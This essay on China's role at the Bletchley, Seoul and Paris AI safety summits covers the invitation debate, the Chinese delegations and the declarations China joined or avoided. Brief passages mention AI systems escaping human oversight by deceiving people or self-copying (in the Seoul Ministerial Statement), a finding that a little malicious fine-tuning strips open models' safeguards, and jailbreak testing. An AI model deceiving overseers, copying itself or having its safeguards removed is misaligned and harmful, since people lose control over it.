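# China at the international AI safety summits from Bletchley to Paris

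## How China came to be invited to the first summit

Between November 2023 and February 2025, governments, AI companies and researchers met at three international summits on advanced artificial intelligence, and China attended all three. Britain hosted the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Britain and South Korea jointly hosted the second, the AI Seoul Summit, on 21 and 22 May 2024, and France hosted the third, the AI Action Summit, in Paris in February 2025. Although the Seoul summit's title dropped the word "safety", the UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* still described AI safety as the focus of the discussions.

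The main subject at Bletchley was frontier AI. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a UK government briefing for the meeting, defined this as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. In 2023 these were mainly large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. Officials singled out the risks of misuse, for example in a biological or cyber attack, and of losing control over advanced systems. They left misinformation, bias and mass automation mostly to other forums and limited the meeting to about 100 participants.

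An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced the first one on 26 October 2023, six days before the summit opened.

The texts that governments agreed at these summits are political statements, not treaties. They record a shared view or an intention, and a government that ignores one breaks no law. Sunak was fairly open about how little he was asking for. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said he wanted a first international statement on the nature of the risks, and proposed an expert panel, inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, to report on the state of the science. Britain wanted governments to label AI as capable of "catastrophic harm", according to a Bloomberg report on a draft communiqué carried by Fortune (2023).

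### China's position in October 2023

On 18 October 2023, two weeks before the summit, Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at the opening of the Belt and Road Forum, a gathering built around China's overseas infrastructure programme. In his *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, asked the Secretary-General to circulate the text as a General Assembly document. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation whose chief executive attended the summit, judged the initiative in *AI Safety in China #4* to be the most comprehensive document China had yet issued on international AI governance.

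Parts of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, are close to the British agenda for Bletchley. The Initiative asks developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control" and to build systems that others can review, monitor and trace. It proposes testing and managing systems according to their level of risk, though it names no thresholds and no testing body. It also calls on countries to work together against the misuse of AI by terrorists and organised criminals.

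The other points concern who may build AI and who writes the rules. China says every country, whatever its size, power or political system, should have the same right to develop and use AI. It opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development, and disruption of the AI supply chain through technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures". It wants developing countries to have more representation and to get help closing the gap in their capacity. It supports discussions within the UN framework about establishing an international body to govern AI, but does not call for the body itself. Concordia AI found it unclear what sort of body Beijing had in mind, but expected Beijing to press for a strong presence of developing countries.

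The ministry's own short version had a slightly different emphasis. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), issued on the day of the launch, listed the core components. The list kept the line against exclusive groups and the points on testing, the UN and developing countries. It left out the sentence on human control but kept the word "controllable". This is only one press answer, but it suggests that Beijing was presenting the Initiative primarily as a statement about equality between states, which was hard to square with a small summit convened by a close American ally.

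The United States had tightened its controls on chip exports the day before Xi spoke. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) describes the rules of 17 October 2023, which updated restrictions from a year earlier. Under the new rules an exporter needs a licence for a chip that exceeds either the old performance threshold or a new one for "performance density", which the bureau added to stop manufacturers from designing around the limit. A company with its headquarters in China cannot avoid the licence requirement by ordering through a foreign subsidiary. The bureau also put two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, on its list of restricted parties. Its stated reason was military, though it also mentioned surveillance and human rights.

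China objected to the US semiconductor curbs within a day. The commerce ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and of "unilateral bullying", as Xinhua reported in *Beijing opposes US curbs on semiconductors to China* (2023), and the foreign ministry told Reuters that the curbs violated the principles of fair competition. On 20 October, China announced that exports of certain kinds of graphite would require permits. CSIS interpreted this as retaliation in *China's New Graphite Restrictions*, but Beijing said the rules did not target any particular country, according to Dawn.

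Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) describes the Initiative's language on coercive measures as an apparent reference to the chip rules, and the complaint is clearly about such controls. But the Initiative's release one day after the rules shows little about why China wrote it. The original chip controls were already a year old, and such a broad text is unlikely to have been written overnight.

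### How the British government reached its decision

Britain did not at first announce any plan to invite China. When Sunak announced the summit on a visit to Washington in June 2023, the UK government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, referred to "likeminded allies and companies". The next day his office still spoke only of like-minded countries.

Senior MPs in Rishi Sunak's own Conservative Party urged him to invite China. In *Invite China to your AI summit, senior Tory MPs tell Rishi Sunak* (Devlin, 2023), Tobias Ellwood, who chaired the House of Commons defence committee, said China should "absolutely" be there, and compared AI with nuclear power as a technology that needed strict international rules. Alicia Kearns, chair of the foreign affairs committee, wanted China invited because Britain needed to understand Chinese capabilities better.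 In August Max Tegmark, a physicist prominent in the campaign for AI safety, warned in The National (2023) that leaving China out could persuade Beijing that the West meant to use AI against it.

At the end of August James Cleverly became the first British foreign secretary to visit China in five years. Within weeks the press reported that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher in March on suspicion of spying for China, which he denied. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader whom China had sanctioned, argued on Channel 4 News, in *'I don't believe [China] should be at the AI summit'* (2023), that China should not attend. The state-run China Daily also objected to the uncertainty over China's role. In an editorial on 17 September it mocked Britain's "flip-flopping", blamed American objections for talk of only a partial role for China, and called it ludicrous that a Chinese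 delegation should wait for the decisions of "like-minded" countries.

Cleverly confirmed the invitation two days later, on 19 September. He argued that the risks of AI could not be contained if one of the leading players was absent (VOA, *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit*). Hughes (2023) reported in *China invited to Rishi Sunak's AI summit despite Westminster spy row* that Sunak's representatives were still working out the nature of China's participation.

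An MP asked the government how it had assessed the national security implications of inviting China. In a reply on 17 October, published by the UK Parliament under the heading *China* (2023), ministers repeated Cleverly's reasoning and called the invitation a matter of national interest. They gave no assessment of any security risk from the visit itself.

The dispute peaked on 26 October. That morning the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, confirmed on the radio that China had accepted, but added that ministers would wait to see who turned up, as LBC reported in *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden*. Sunak then defended the invitation in his speech at the Royal Society, saying that no AI strategy could be serious without "at least trying to engage" all the leading AI powers. Later that day his predecessor, Liz Truss, published a letter asking him to withdraw the invitation.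 Sunak himself would not promise that the Chinese would come. Chatham House thought Beijing was keeping open the option of withdrawing late because of the chip controls, but China did not withdraw.

### The case for the invitation and the case against

The government's case began with the claim that China was a leading AI developer, which needed some qualification for frontier AI in 2023. In *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023), Jeffrey Ding, a specialist on Chinese technology at George Washington University, said that Baidu's chatbot lagged behind ChatGPT, which sometimes did better even with prompts in Chinese. Ding still thought the invitation was important because China was one of the two major players and its companies were investing heavily to catch up. The claim holds if read as a forecast that China would become a leading developer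 of frontier AI.

Chinese models might one day endanger people in Britain, but that did not show that two days of talks would make anyone safer. Ministers who spoke of keeping the public safe were promising more than a communiqué could deliver. The best reason for inviting China from the start came from outside government. *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, by Garfinkel and Heim, drew on a workshop held that year by their research organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Several participants pointed out that much of the discussion would otherwise take place in the G7 and the OECD, groups of rich democracies that exclude China by default, while the UN struggles to make progress. The case for inviting China was also that it would more readily adopt rules it had helped to write, and that its policy on advanced AI could still be influenced. The evidence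 for this was modest: prominent Chinese academics had signed a public statement on extinction risk, and Chinese actors were signalling an interest in global governance. But for the argument to hold, the summit only had to be the first of many meetings.

Garfinkel and Heim also noted drawbacks to inviting China. A Chinese delegation might deter other guests, add to the disagreement at the summit, and keep people from speaking freely on some topics.

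Truss objected that "no reasonable person" expected China to keep to anything agreed at such a summit, given its attitude to international law. City A.M.'s *'No reasonable person' can expect China to play by AI rules* quotes her letter at length. But Sunak wanted a common description of the risks, which would contain little for China to violate. Her objection would be more serious against an arms-control agreement, in which each side gives something up because the other does. Her reasoning does weaken the government's position in another way, because if China could sign the text without committing itself to much, its signature would be weak evidence of its intentions. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggested to Henshall that talking about safety might simply buy Beijing time for its own development. Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance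 Initiative, answered such pessimism by citing the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, on which Washington and Moscow cooperated while on bad terms. But that treaty is binding and backed by inspections, and Bletchley was to produce neither binding commitments nor inspections.

Truss also cited the removal of equipment made by Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, from Britain's 5G networks. The comparison is loose, because network equipment stays in place for years, while a delegation leaves after the summit. Bob Seely, a Conservative MP who wanted a harder line on Beijing but welcomed the invitation, expressed the security worry better. He told Forrest and Devlin (2023), in *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China*, that China might see what everyone was up to and then do its own thing. Lord Camrose, the minister for AI, responded to that worry in City A.M.'s *UK minister*,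 saying that the talks would cover safety and that Britain would share technological advances only with allies.

Duncan Smith objected to the invitation whether or not China kept its word. He told the Daily Mail, in remarks that HuffPost UK repeated, that engaging with Beijing "only makes us look weak". On this view, the invitation was a concession to China. It may have been, but Britain was also getting something in return. Several G7 leaders were staying away, and Chatham House argued that a Chinese presence would help Britain to assert a role in AI governance. The only clear sign of Beijing's view from before the announcement is the China Daily editorial, in which the paper scorned British hesitation.

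The British government compromised with its critics by inviting Chinese officials to only the first day of discussions and reserving the second for like-minded countries. China Daily had called a similar arrangement ludicrous in September.

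## Who represented China and which meetings they attended

### Wu Zhaohui at Bletchley

Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, led the Chinese delegation at Bletchley. He was a computer scientist and was president of Zhejiang University until 2022. In June 2023 he told a conference in Beijing that ChatGPT was speeding up the arrival of general AI and leading a new industrial revolution, according to news coverage translated in CSIS's *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development*. He also spoke of "superintelligence", which he expected to come from combining biological and machine intelligence and to become more valuable and more disruptive. Most of the speech was about work, business and growth.

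Reuters reported that representatives of the foreign ministry, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba and Tencent would join him. The UK government's list of attendees put the academy and Concordia AI under academia and civil society, and Alibaba and Tencent with the other companies. Baidu is not on the list.

Wu spoke at the opening plenary on 1 November. In its programme, the UK government gave this slot to "nations at the frontier of AI development", but China was attending "as a developing country", according to state broadcaster CGTN's *Chinese vice science minister leads delegation to AI Summit in UK* (2023). Wu shared the stage with Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, whose department had tightened the chip controls two weeks earlier. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, called the Chinese officials' attendance a "massive" gesture in an interview quoted in NBC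 DFW's *China says it will back global consensus on AI* (2023).

Concordia AI reported that Wu called for AI to remain under human control and for stronger management of its risks. RTHK used the first point in the headline of its report, *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023). This part of the speech was closest to the British agenda, which included a roundtable on loss of control that day. It committed China to very little, since almost nobody argues for the opposite and Wu is not reported to have proposed any test or threshold.

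More contentiously, he called for countries to share AI knowledge and make the technology available to the public "on open source terms", in the official translation quoted by Coulter, Sandle and James of Reuters. Anyone can download and alter an open model. According to the same issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, a team led from Shanghai AI Laboratory had just found that 100 malicious examples and one hour on a single graphics processor were enough to make open models, including two Chinese ones, produce harmful content.

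Wu also said that all countries, regardless of size, had equal rights to develop and use AI, and he asked for developing countries to have more of a voice in governing it. Xinhua's *China calls for global cooperation at AI safety summit* (2023) added that the delegation wanted to narrow the gaps between countries in AI and in their capacity to govern it, and that it would hold bilateral talks with "relevant countries", which the article did not name.

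Bill Drexel, the Washington analyst who had suspected Beijing of playing for time, told Henshall that two of these claims hinted at tensions with the United States. He took the equal right to develop AI as an allusion to the chip controls. The other claim was Wu's defense of open release, which Drexel thought was a practice that benefits China and that some in the West were starting to abandon for fear of misuse.

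Drexel is probably right about the chips. Wu's phrase about an equal right to develop AI came almost word for word from Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, which also complained of coercive measures. But the borrowing also means that Wu was reciting national policy, as he would have before most audiences. He may have softened it, since the passages that Coulter and colleagues, NBC DFW and Xinhua reported don't include the Initiative's attack on "exclusive groups" or coercive measures.

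The interpretation of the open-source remark is less convincing, because open release also had powerful American defenders, especially Meta. There is also a safety argument for open release. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance*, Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, argued during the 2025 Paris summit that openness has risks but helps people find and fix vulnerabilities in time. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio replied that bad actors could misuse open models, though he accepted that openness made problems easier to spot.

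### The second day at Bletchley

Under the UK government's programme for 2 November, Sunak was to convene a small group of governments, companies and experts while Donelan reconvened "international counterparts" to agree next steps. The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI safety summit* (2023) lists the US, the EU, Italy, France, Germany, Australia and the UN among Sunak's expected guests, with Japan, South Korea and Singapore joining by video, but does not list China.

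Wu missed the day's public events, the official handshakes and the family photograph. At the closing press conference, a journalist asked Sunak why he had excluded China from the final day. Sunak did not answer directly, but said he had got the outcome he wanted. The next day, Wu's ministry told Reuters he had attended a ministerial meeting on the Thursday. When Reuters asked why Wu had not appeared in public, the ministry referred the question to the British department in charge, and a British spokesperson declined to discuss individual countries' participation. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) has the fullest account.

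The two accounts are easier to reconcile than the headline suggests, because the ministry claimed attendance at a ministerial meeting, not at Sunak's sessions, and the British programme had a separate track for ministers. The chairs' summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) describe three roundtables that day. Dowden chaired one on priorities for the next five years, the same subject as Sunak's first session. Donelan chaired another on follow-up to the summit, and she and Cleverly chaired the third, on opportunities for collaboration, which covered development goals at some length.

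Wu most likely attended one of Donelan's two meetings. At the first, participants discussed a planned scientific report on frontier AI, and countries were asked to nominate experts to its advisory panel. This was as relevant to China as to any other country, because all the countries at Bletchley had agreed to support the report, according to the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*. But the meeting summaries don't name the participating countries, and the only direct evidence that Wu was there is his own ministry's statement. Britain did not deny this, though that is only weak evidence because its policy was not to comment on any country.

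Three explanations circulated for China's absence from Sunak's session. Dowden had offered the first on Bloomberg TV on 1 November, saying that like-minded countries would work together in some sessions and "it might not be appropriate for China to join". The second was protocol, since Wu was junior to the other guests, who included the US vice president and the president of the European Commission. The third was that China did not back the safety testing statement that came out of the session.

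Dowden's explanation fits best because it matches a plan Britain had made beforehand. Rank might explain the photograph but not the session, because Britain chose the guests by country, and Beijing had little reason to send anyone more senior to a summit whose leaders' session was closed to it. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) later described the testing statement as an outcome of the "Bletchley Leaders' Session". If China was never meant to be in that session, the absence of its name from the statement does not show that it refused. Britain may also have kept the group small because it wanted an agreement on testing that it did not expect, or did not want, China to join. Reuters asked the Chinese ministry why China had not agreed to the proposal and got no answer.

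It is not known whether British officials ever showed the Chinese the testing text, which meeting Wu attended, or whether he spoke there. It is also unclear why neither government would discuss something so harmless. Britain's reason may have been domestic politics, since senior Conservatives had objected to China coming at all.

### An unnamed representative in Seoul

The Seoul summit of May 2024 was similarly divided between a leaders' session and a ministers' meeting. Sunak and the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, chaired the virtual leaders' session, which opened the summit on 21 May and was for "a limited number of participants", according to the programme in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders' text lists Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. According to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, the hosts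 followed the Bletchley invitation list and invited China only to the ministers' meeting.

China attended that meeting, which the two countries' technology ministers chaired in person on 22 May. The best evidence is *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), in which Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications lists China among 19 governments at the ministers' sessions. The UK government's list also includes China, but it covers the summit as a whole. Eight of the governments that Britain had listed for Bletchley, including Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya, are missing from the Seoul list, so China's return was not automatic.

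Neither list gives the Chinese representative's name or rank, and no published account in English, Chinese or Korean appears to give them. Wu had left the science ministry in April to become a vice president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The academy also attended the summit, but there is no sign that Wu did. Trivium China's *China holds back at Seoul AI summit* (2024) compared Beijing to a guest who comes to the party but refuses to have fun.

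The best-documented Chinese contribution in Seoul came from outside government. Brian Tse, the chief executive of Concordia AI, spoke in the first part of the ministers' session, on AI safety. In the transcript that Concordia AI published, he urged governments to agree on red lines, meaning risks that no country should tolerate, and on what to do when a model comes close to one. He also wanted continuous testing by an international network covering all the main centres of frontier AI development. As an example, he said that at least one major government-affiliated think tank and two government-funded laboratories in China were already testing for threats such as cyber attacks and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards). Tse was one of ten guests from academia and civil society and spoke for his own organisation, so his remarks are good evidence of what some Chinese specialists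 wanted but cannot replace the missing government statement.

Despite this low profile, Beijing was still discussing AI with Western governments. On 14 May, a week before the summit, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first talks devoted to AI. China and France also issued a joint statement on AI and global governance that month, during Xi's visit to France.

### Zhang Guoqing in Paris

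China said in the Franco-Chinese statement that it was willing to attend the 2025 Paris summit, according to a press answer by foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's Vice Premier ZHANG Guoqing will attend Paris AI Action Summit* (2025). Lin did not suggest that the statement had specified who would attend, but he called the choice of envoy "a concrete step" in carrying out what the two presidents had agreed.

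China's envoy to the Paris summit was Zhang Guoqing, a vice premier and member of the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body of about two dozen people. He travelled as Xi Jinping's special representative. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced on 7 February, in *President Xi Jinping's Special Representative and Vice Premier of the State Council* (2025), that he would be in France from 9 to 12 February at the host's invitation.

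Zhang told the summit on 10 February that China was willing to work with other countries to promote AI development, safeguard security and share the results, according to Xinhua's *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025). He presented Xi's Initiative as China's solution for governing AI, and called for AI to serve good ends and for wider access to its benefits. He also invited the world's developers to a conference in Shanghai later that month. Xinhua's summary includes nothing about human control, which Wu had raised at Bletchley, but Zhang may have said more.

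Zhang met Emmanuel Macron the same day. According to the Chinese account, Macron thanked Xi for sending a special representative and reaffirmed France's "strategic autonomy", French leaders' term for not simply following Washington. Zhang spoke of developing relations over the next 60 years. He also appeared in the leaders' group photograph on 11 February. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reported that Chinese institutions also used the summit to launch CnAISDA, their counterpart to the AI safety institutes.

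Zhang ranked two grades above Wu in the Chinese state hierarchy, with full ministers in between. Geopolitechs noted the rise in rank, and that Wu had not held the title of special representative. There is some evidence that Beijing took AI governance much more seriously in 2025 than in 2023. Lin called China "a major AI power", whereas coverage of Bletchley had presented it as a modest developing country. Concordia AI also reported that one of China's seven most senior officials had recently warned at Davos against unrestrained competition in AI.

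But Paris also offered a vice premier more than Bletchley had. At Bletchley he would have spent the second day outside the leaders' session and probably away from the cameras, as Wu did. In Paris he could sit and be photographed with heads of state. Xi had also personally agreed with Macron that China would attend, so sending a vice minister would have looked like a snub to France. The comparison also rests on only two delegations, because China's representative in Seoul is not named, and the two summits differed in host and format as well as date.

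Zhang's portfolio, as well as his seniority, suggests what Beijing's priorities were. He was responsible for industry, information technology and workplace safety, and Geopolitechs described him as an official who saw AI mainly as a way to upgrade manufacturing. That focus suited the French agenda. French officials had told CSIS that AI safety would be only one of its five topics.

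## Which summit documents China joined and which it did not

Governments produced five main texts at the three summits, and China joined the first and last. The numbers below are for the day each text came out. New Zealand has since joined the Bletchley Declaration.

| Text | Date | Adherents | What it asks of governments | China | US | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Study frontier AI risks together and support an inclusive research network | Yes | Yes | Yes |
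| Safety testing statement | 2 November 2023 | 10 countries and the EU | See that outsiders test new models, and work towards shared methods | No | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Support AI safety institutes and links between them | No | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Help to identify thresholds for severe risk, and promote external evaluations | No | Yes | Yes |
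| Paris Statement | 11 February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Widen access to AI, make it sustainable and take part in UN processes | Yes | No | No |

It is doubtful that anyone literally signed the Bletchley Declaration. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) ends with a list of "countries represented" and has no signature block. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) says that the countries attending "agreed to" the text, although CSIS called it a commitment "signed by leaders". There is no evidence that Wu Zhaohui personally signed anything. The word "signed" is better supported for Paris, because the French presidency published a list of signatory countries and Beijing itself referred to "China's signing".

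Reports differ on how many signed the Paris declaration. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* counts 61 countries and regional blocs, while *Why won't U.S., UK sign AI pact despite criticism* (2025), from the state broadcaster CGTN, gives 61 countries. The official list in the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025) has 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, 60 in total, and the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the same names. Reuters reported that the Élysée said on the day that more countries could still sign, so a late addition may explain the 61. The list in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) includes Estonia twice, omits Cambodia and adds 13 organisations. China is on all of these lists.

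### What the texts commit governments to

Britain wanted governments to acknowledge that AI could do catastrophic harm, and it got China to do so in the Bletchley Declaration. The Declaration says the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional, and names cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. It also says that developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for making these models safe, including by testing them.

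Governments themselves committed to less. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, to develop risk-based policies in their own countries, and to support an "internationally inclusive" network of research on frontier AI safety. They also accepted that their approaches might differ with national circumstances and laws. A government could meet these commitments by continuing its existing policy and sending experts to meetings.

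The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), issued the next day, was more demanding. In it, ten countries, the EU and ten companies recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models. Governments accepted an increasing role in seeing that frontier models developed in their countries were externally evaluated, before and after release, for dangers to national security, public safety and society. They planned to invest in their own testing capability and to work towards shared methods and, in time, shared standards. They would also share results, when it was safe, with countries where a model would be deployed.

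The statement describes the governments that would work together on this as having "aligned interests and relevant capabilities". That made China an unlikely participant, since Washington had just restricted its access to advanced chips on military grounds. The statement names no Chinese company either, although Alibaba and Tencent were at the summit.

The leaders' text from Seoul was more openly a document of like-minded countries. According to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the leaders called for cooperation to "protect and promote democratic values". They also supported the G7 Hiroshima Process code of conduct for AI developers and welcomed an annex on linking their AI safety institutes.

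The Seoul Ministerial Statement had much wider support, including from India, Saudi Arabia, Rwanda and Nigeria, and was more specific about the risks. Ministers recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it meaningfully helped terrorists or other non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, or if it could escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify the thresholds at which such risks would be severe without safeguards.

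The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this statement as the first agreement to develop "shared risk thresholds", but in it ministers stated only "the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. They set no threshold and did not say what a government should do if a model crossed one.

The Paris Statement contains no thresholds. Its priorities begin with access to AI and the digital divide, followed by trustworthy AI, innovation, jobs, sustainability and international cooperation. The practical measures were a platform and incubator for AI in the public interest, an observatory on AI's energy use, and a network of observatories on AI's effects on work. China was not among the nine countries that founded the platform.

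In the Paris statement's one short paragraph on safety, the signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits as "essential" to international cooperation on AI safety and noted the voluntary commitments launched there. China therefore praised the Seoul summit even though it had not joined the government texts issued there. The signatories also reaffirmed their commitment to a UN dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel, and named the 2025 World AI Conference, which China held in Shanghai, as one of the next milestones.

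### Explanations for China's choices

China did not join the safety testing statement or the Seoul Declaration because both came out of leaders' sessions to which the hosts had not invited it. Its absence from the Seoul Ministerial Statement is harder to explain, because China attended the ministers' meeting. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported that China was present but "not part of the agreements".

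Neither China nor Britain appears to have said publicly why China did not join the statement. The UK government noted only that China had "engaged in today's discussions on AI safety" and that it looked forward to continued engagement with China, which suggests that Britain would have let China join. Indonesia and Kenya joined even though neither is on Britain's list of those who attended in Seoul, which also suggests that the organisers were not being strict. China probably chose to stay out, but this is an inference, since nobody has published an account of how ministers negotiated the text.

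Human-rights language is a weak explanation for China's absence from the Ministerial Statement. China had already joined the Bletchley Declaration, which referred to protecting "human rights and fundamental freedoms", and in Paris it endorsed a "human rights based" approach to AI. The Ministerial Statement refers to human rights in much the same terms. The phrase about democratic values, to which Beijing might well have objected, appears only in the leaders' Declaration.

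Reluctance to accept outside testing would explain the record better, since all three texts that China did not join deal with testing or the institutes that carry it out. But the Bletchley Declaration, which China joined, also mentioned evaluations and tools for safety testing, and China's own Global AI Governance Initiative calls for testing according to risk. The Ministerial Statement concerned each government's role in promoting external evaluations of models developed in its own jurisdiction, so it would not have sent foreign inspectors into Chinese laboratories.

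A narrower version of the objection is more plausible. Beijing may not have wanted to endorse thresholds that others would define and might later use to judge Chinese models. It had more reason to worry because the ministers were building on priorities from the previous day's leaders' session, which had taken place without China. They also planned to share evaluation datasets through "our AI safety institutes or other relevant institutions", and China did not yet have such an institute. Still, several countries that joined also had no institute and had missed the leaders' session. No Chinese official is known to have made this argument about Seoul.

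There is more direct evidence, besides the Initiative, that Beijing prefers the UN. Concordia AI reported that at Davos in January 2025, Ding Xuexiang, China's executive vice premier, praised the UN's historical role in nuclear and biological governance and argued that it should also have a central role in AI. The Paris Statement suited this preference better. But the preference does not predict which texts China joins. China agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, which mentions the UN's development goals but gives the UN no part in governing AI. The Seoul Declaration, which China was not asked to join, welcomed a General Assembly resolution on AI and the talks on a UN digital compact.

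The drafting of the Paris Statement seems to have been friendlier to China. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) contains a draft dated 7 February, three days before the summit, that already names the World AI Conference as a milestone and includes the human-rights wording. France, or its co-chair India, had evidently considered what China would want, although the draft does not show who asked for the reference. This is fairly weak evidence that China contributed to the text, but there is no comparable evidence for Seoul.

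In a separate series of summits on military AI, China joined about 60 other nations in endorsing a modest "call to action" in The Hague in 2023, but did not back the follow-up, a non-binding "blueprint", in Seoul in September 2024. According to DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use*, the Dutch defence minister said the meetings had moved from creating a shared understanding to "getting more towards action". Fox News (2024) reported that the Chinese spokesperson Mao Ning, when asked about the summit, said that China had sent a delegation. She also pointed to Xi's Initiative, but did not explain the decision.

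In both series, China agreed to a general first text and stayed out of a more specific second one without saying why. Caution about concrete commitments therefore seems a likelier explanation than objections to particular wording, but this is a guess from very few cases, and military AI raises issues of its own. China's support for the Paris Statement, which applies only to civil uses, also fits this explanation, because the statement committed its signatories to little.

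### The American and British refusals in Paris

The United States and Britain declined to join the Paris Statement for different reasons. The US government gave no formal explanation. The closest it came was a speech at the summit by Vice President JD Vance, who said that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry" and that American AI would not become a tool for "authoritarian censorship". He also complained at some length about the EU's rules on privacy and online content.

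This argument had little bearing on the Paris Statement, which imposes no regulations. CSIS reported that the Americans disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Those objections fit the document much better, as its title includes the words "Inclusive and Sustainable".

Vance also attacked China, without naming it. He spoke of cheap technology, from CCTV to 5G equipment, that authoritarian regimes had subsidised and exported. He warned that partnering with such regimes meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master" that would seize its information infrastructure, according to Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*. The month before, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a powerful reasoning model for free, and Nvidia's shares had fallen by 17 per cent. But Vance did not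 say that the US was declining to sign because China had signed.

A spokesman for Keir Starmer, Britain's prime minister, said the Paris text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions" about national security. He added that the government would only sign up to initiatives in the national interest, but would keep working with France. He described the text fairly, as it barely uses the word "security", whereas Britain had put national security at the centre of the safety testing statement. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, still thought Britain's refusal to sign was a mistake, and told reporters that the country risked undercutting its credibility on safe AI.

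The day after the summit, an AFP reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about Vance's remarks and the American refusal. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered without mentioning either directly. He said China took AI safety and security seriously and wanted AI to be inclusive and open-source. He also said China opposed "drawing lines along ideological difference", stretching the concept of national security too far, and politicising trade and technology. The full exchange is in the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on February 12, 2025* (2025).

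Guo said that signing showed China's "positive attitude" towards the development and global governance of AI. He also told reporters that the summit had praised China's work on a UN resolution about helping countries to build AI capacity. The Paris Statement acknowledges General Assembly resolutions on AI in general but does not name that one, so any such praise came from outside the statement.

Many people who had welcomed the Bletchley summit were unhappy with the Paris text. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, urged countries not to sign because it found the text vague and unambitious. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Concordia AI, which generally supports Chinese participation, judged that Paris had failed to produce concrete safety protocols like those from Bletchley and Seoul.

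If these critics are right about the text, China gave up very little by joining it. It did not have to test a model, accept a threshold or share information, and it got international recognition for its conference in Shanghai. The references to human rights were probably the most awkward parts for Beijing, but it had accepted similar language before. France, India and the other signatories gave up just as little. The Bletchley Declaration had not required much either, although by joining it China at least endorsed a description of catastrophic risk.

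### What Chinese companies promised

Zhipu AI, a Beijing-based developer of large language models, went further in Seoul than the Chinese government did. It was among the 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. Michelle Donelan said the companies would set thresholds of risk "beyond which they won't release their models". Companies that had not yet published a framework for measuring the risks of their frontier models were to do so before the Paris summit.

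Two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later. Their signatures show that Beijing did not prevent Chinese firms from making promises about thresholds to an international audience, though not necessarily that it approved of the idea. Some of the largest Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, did not join.

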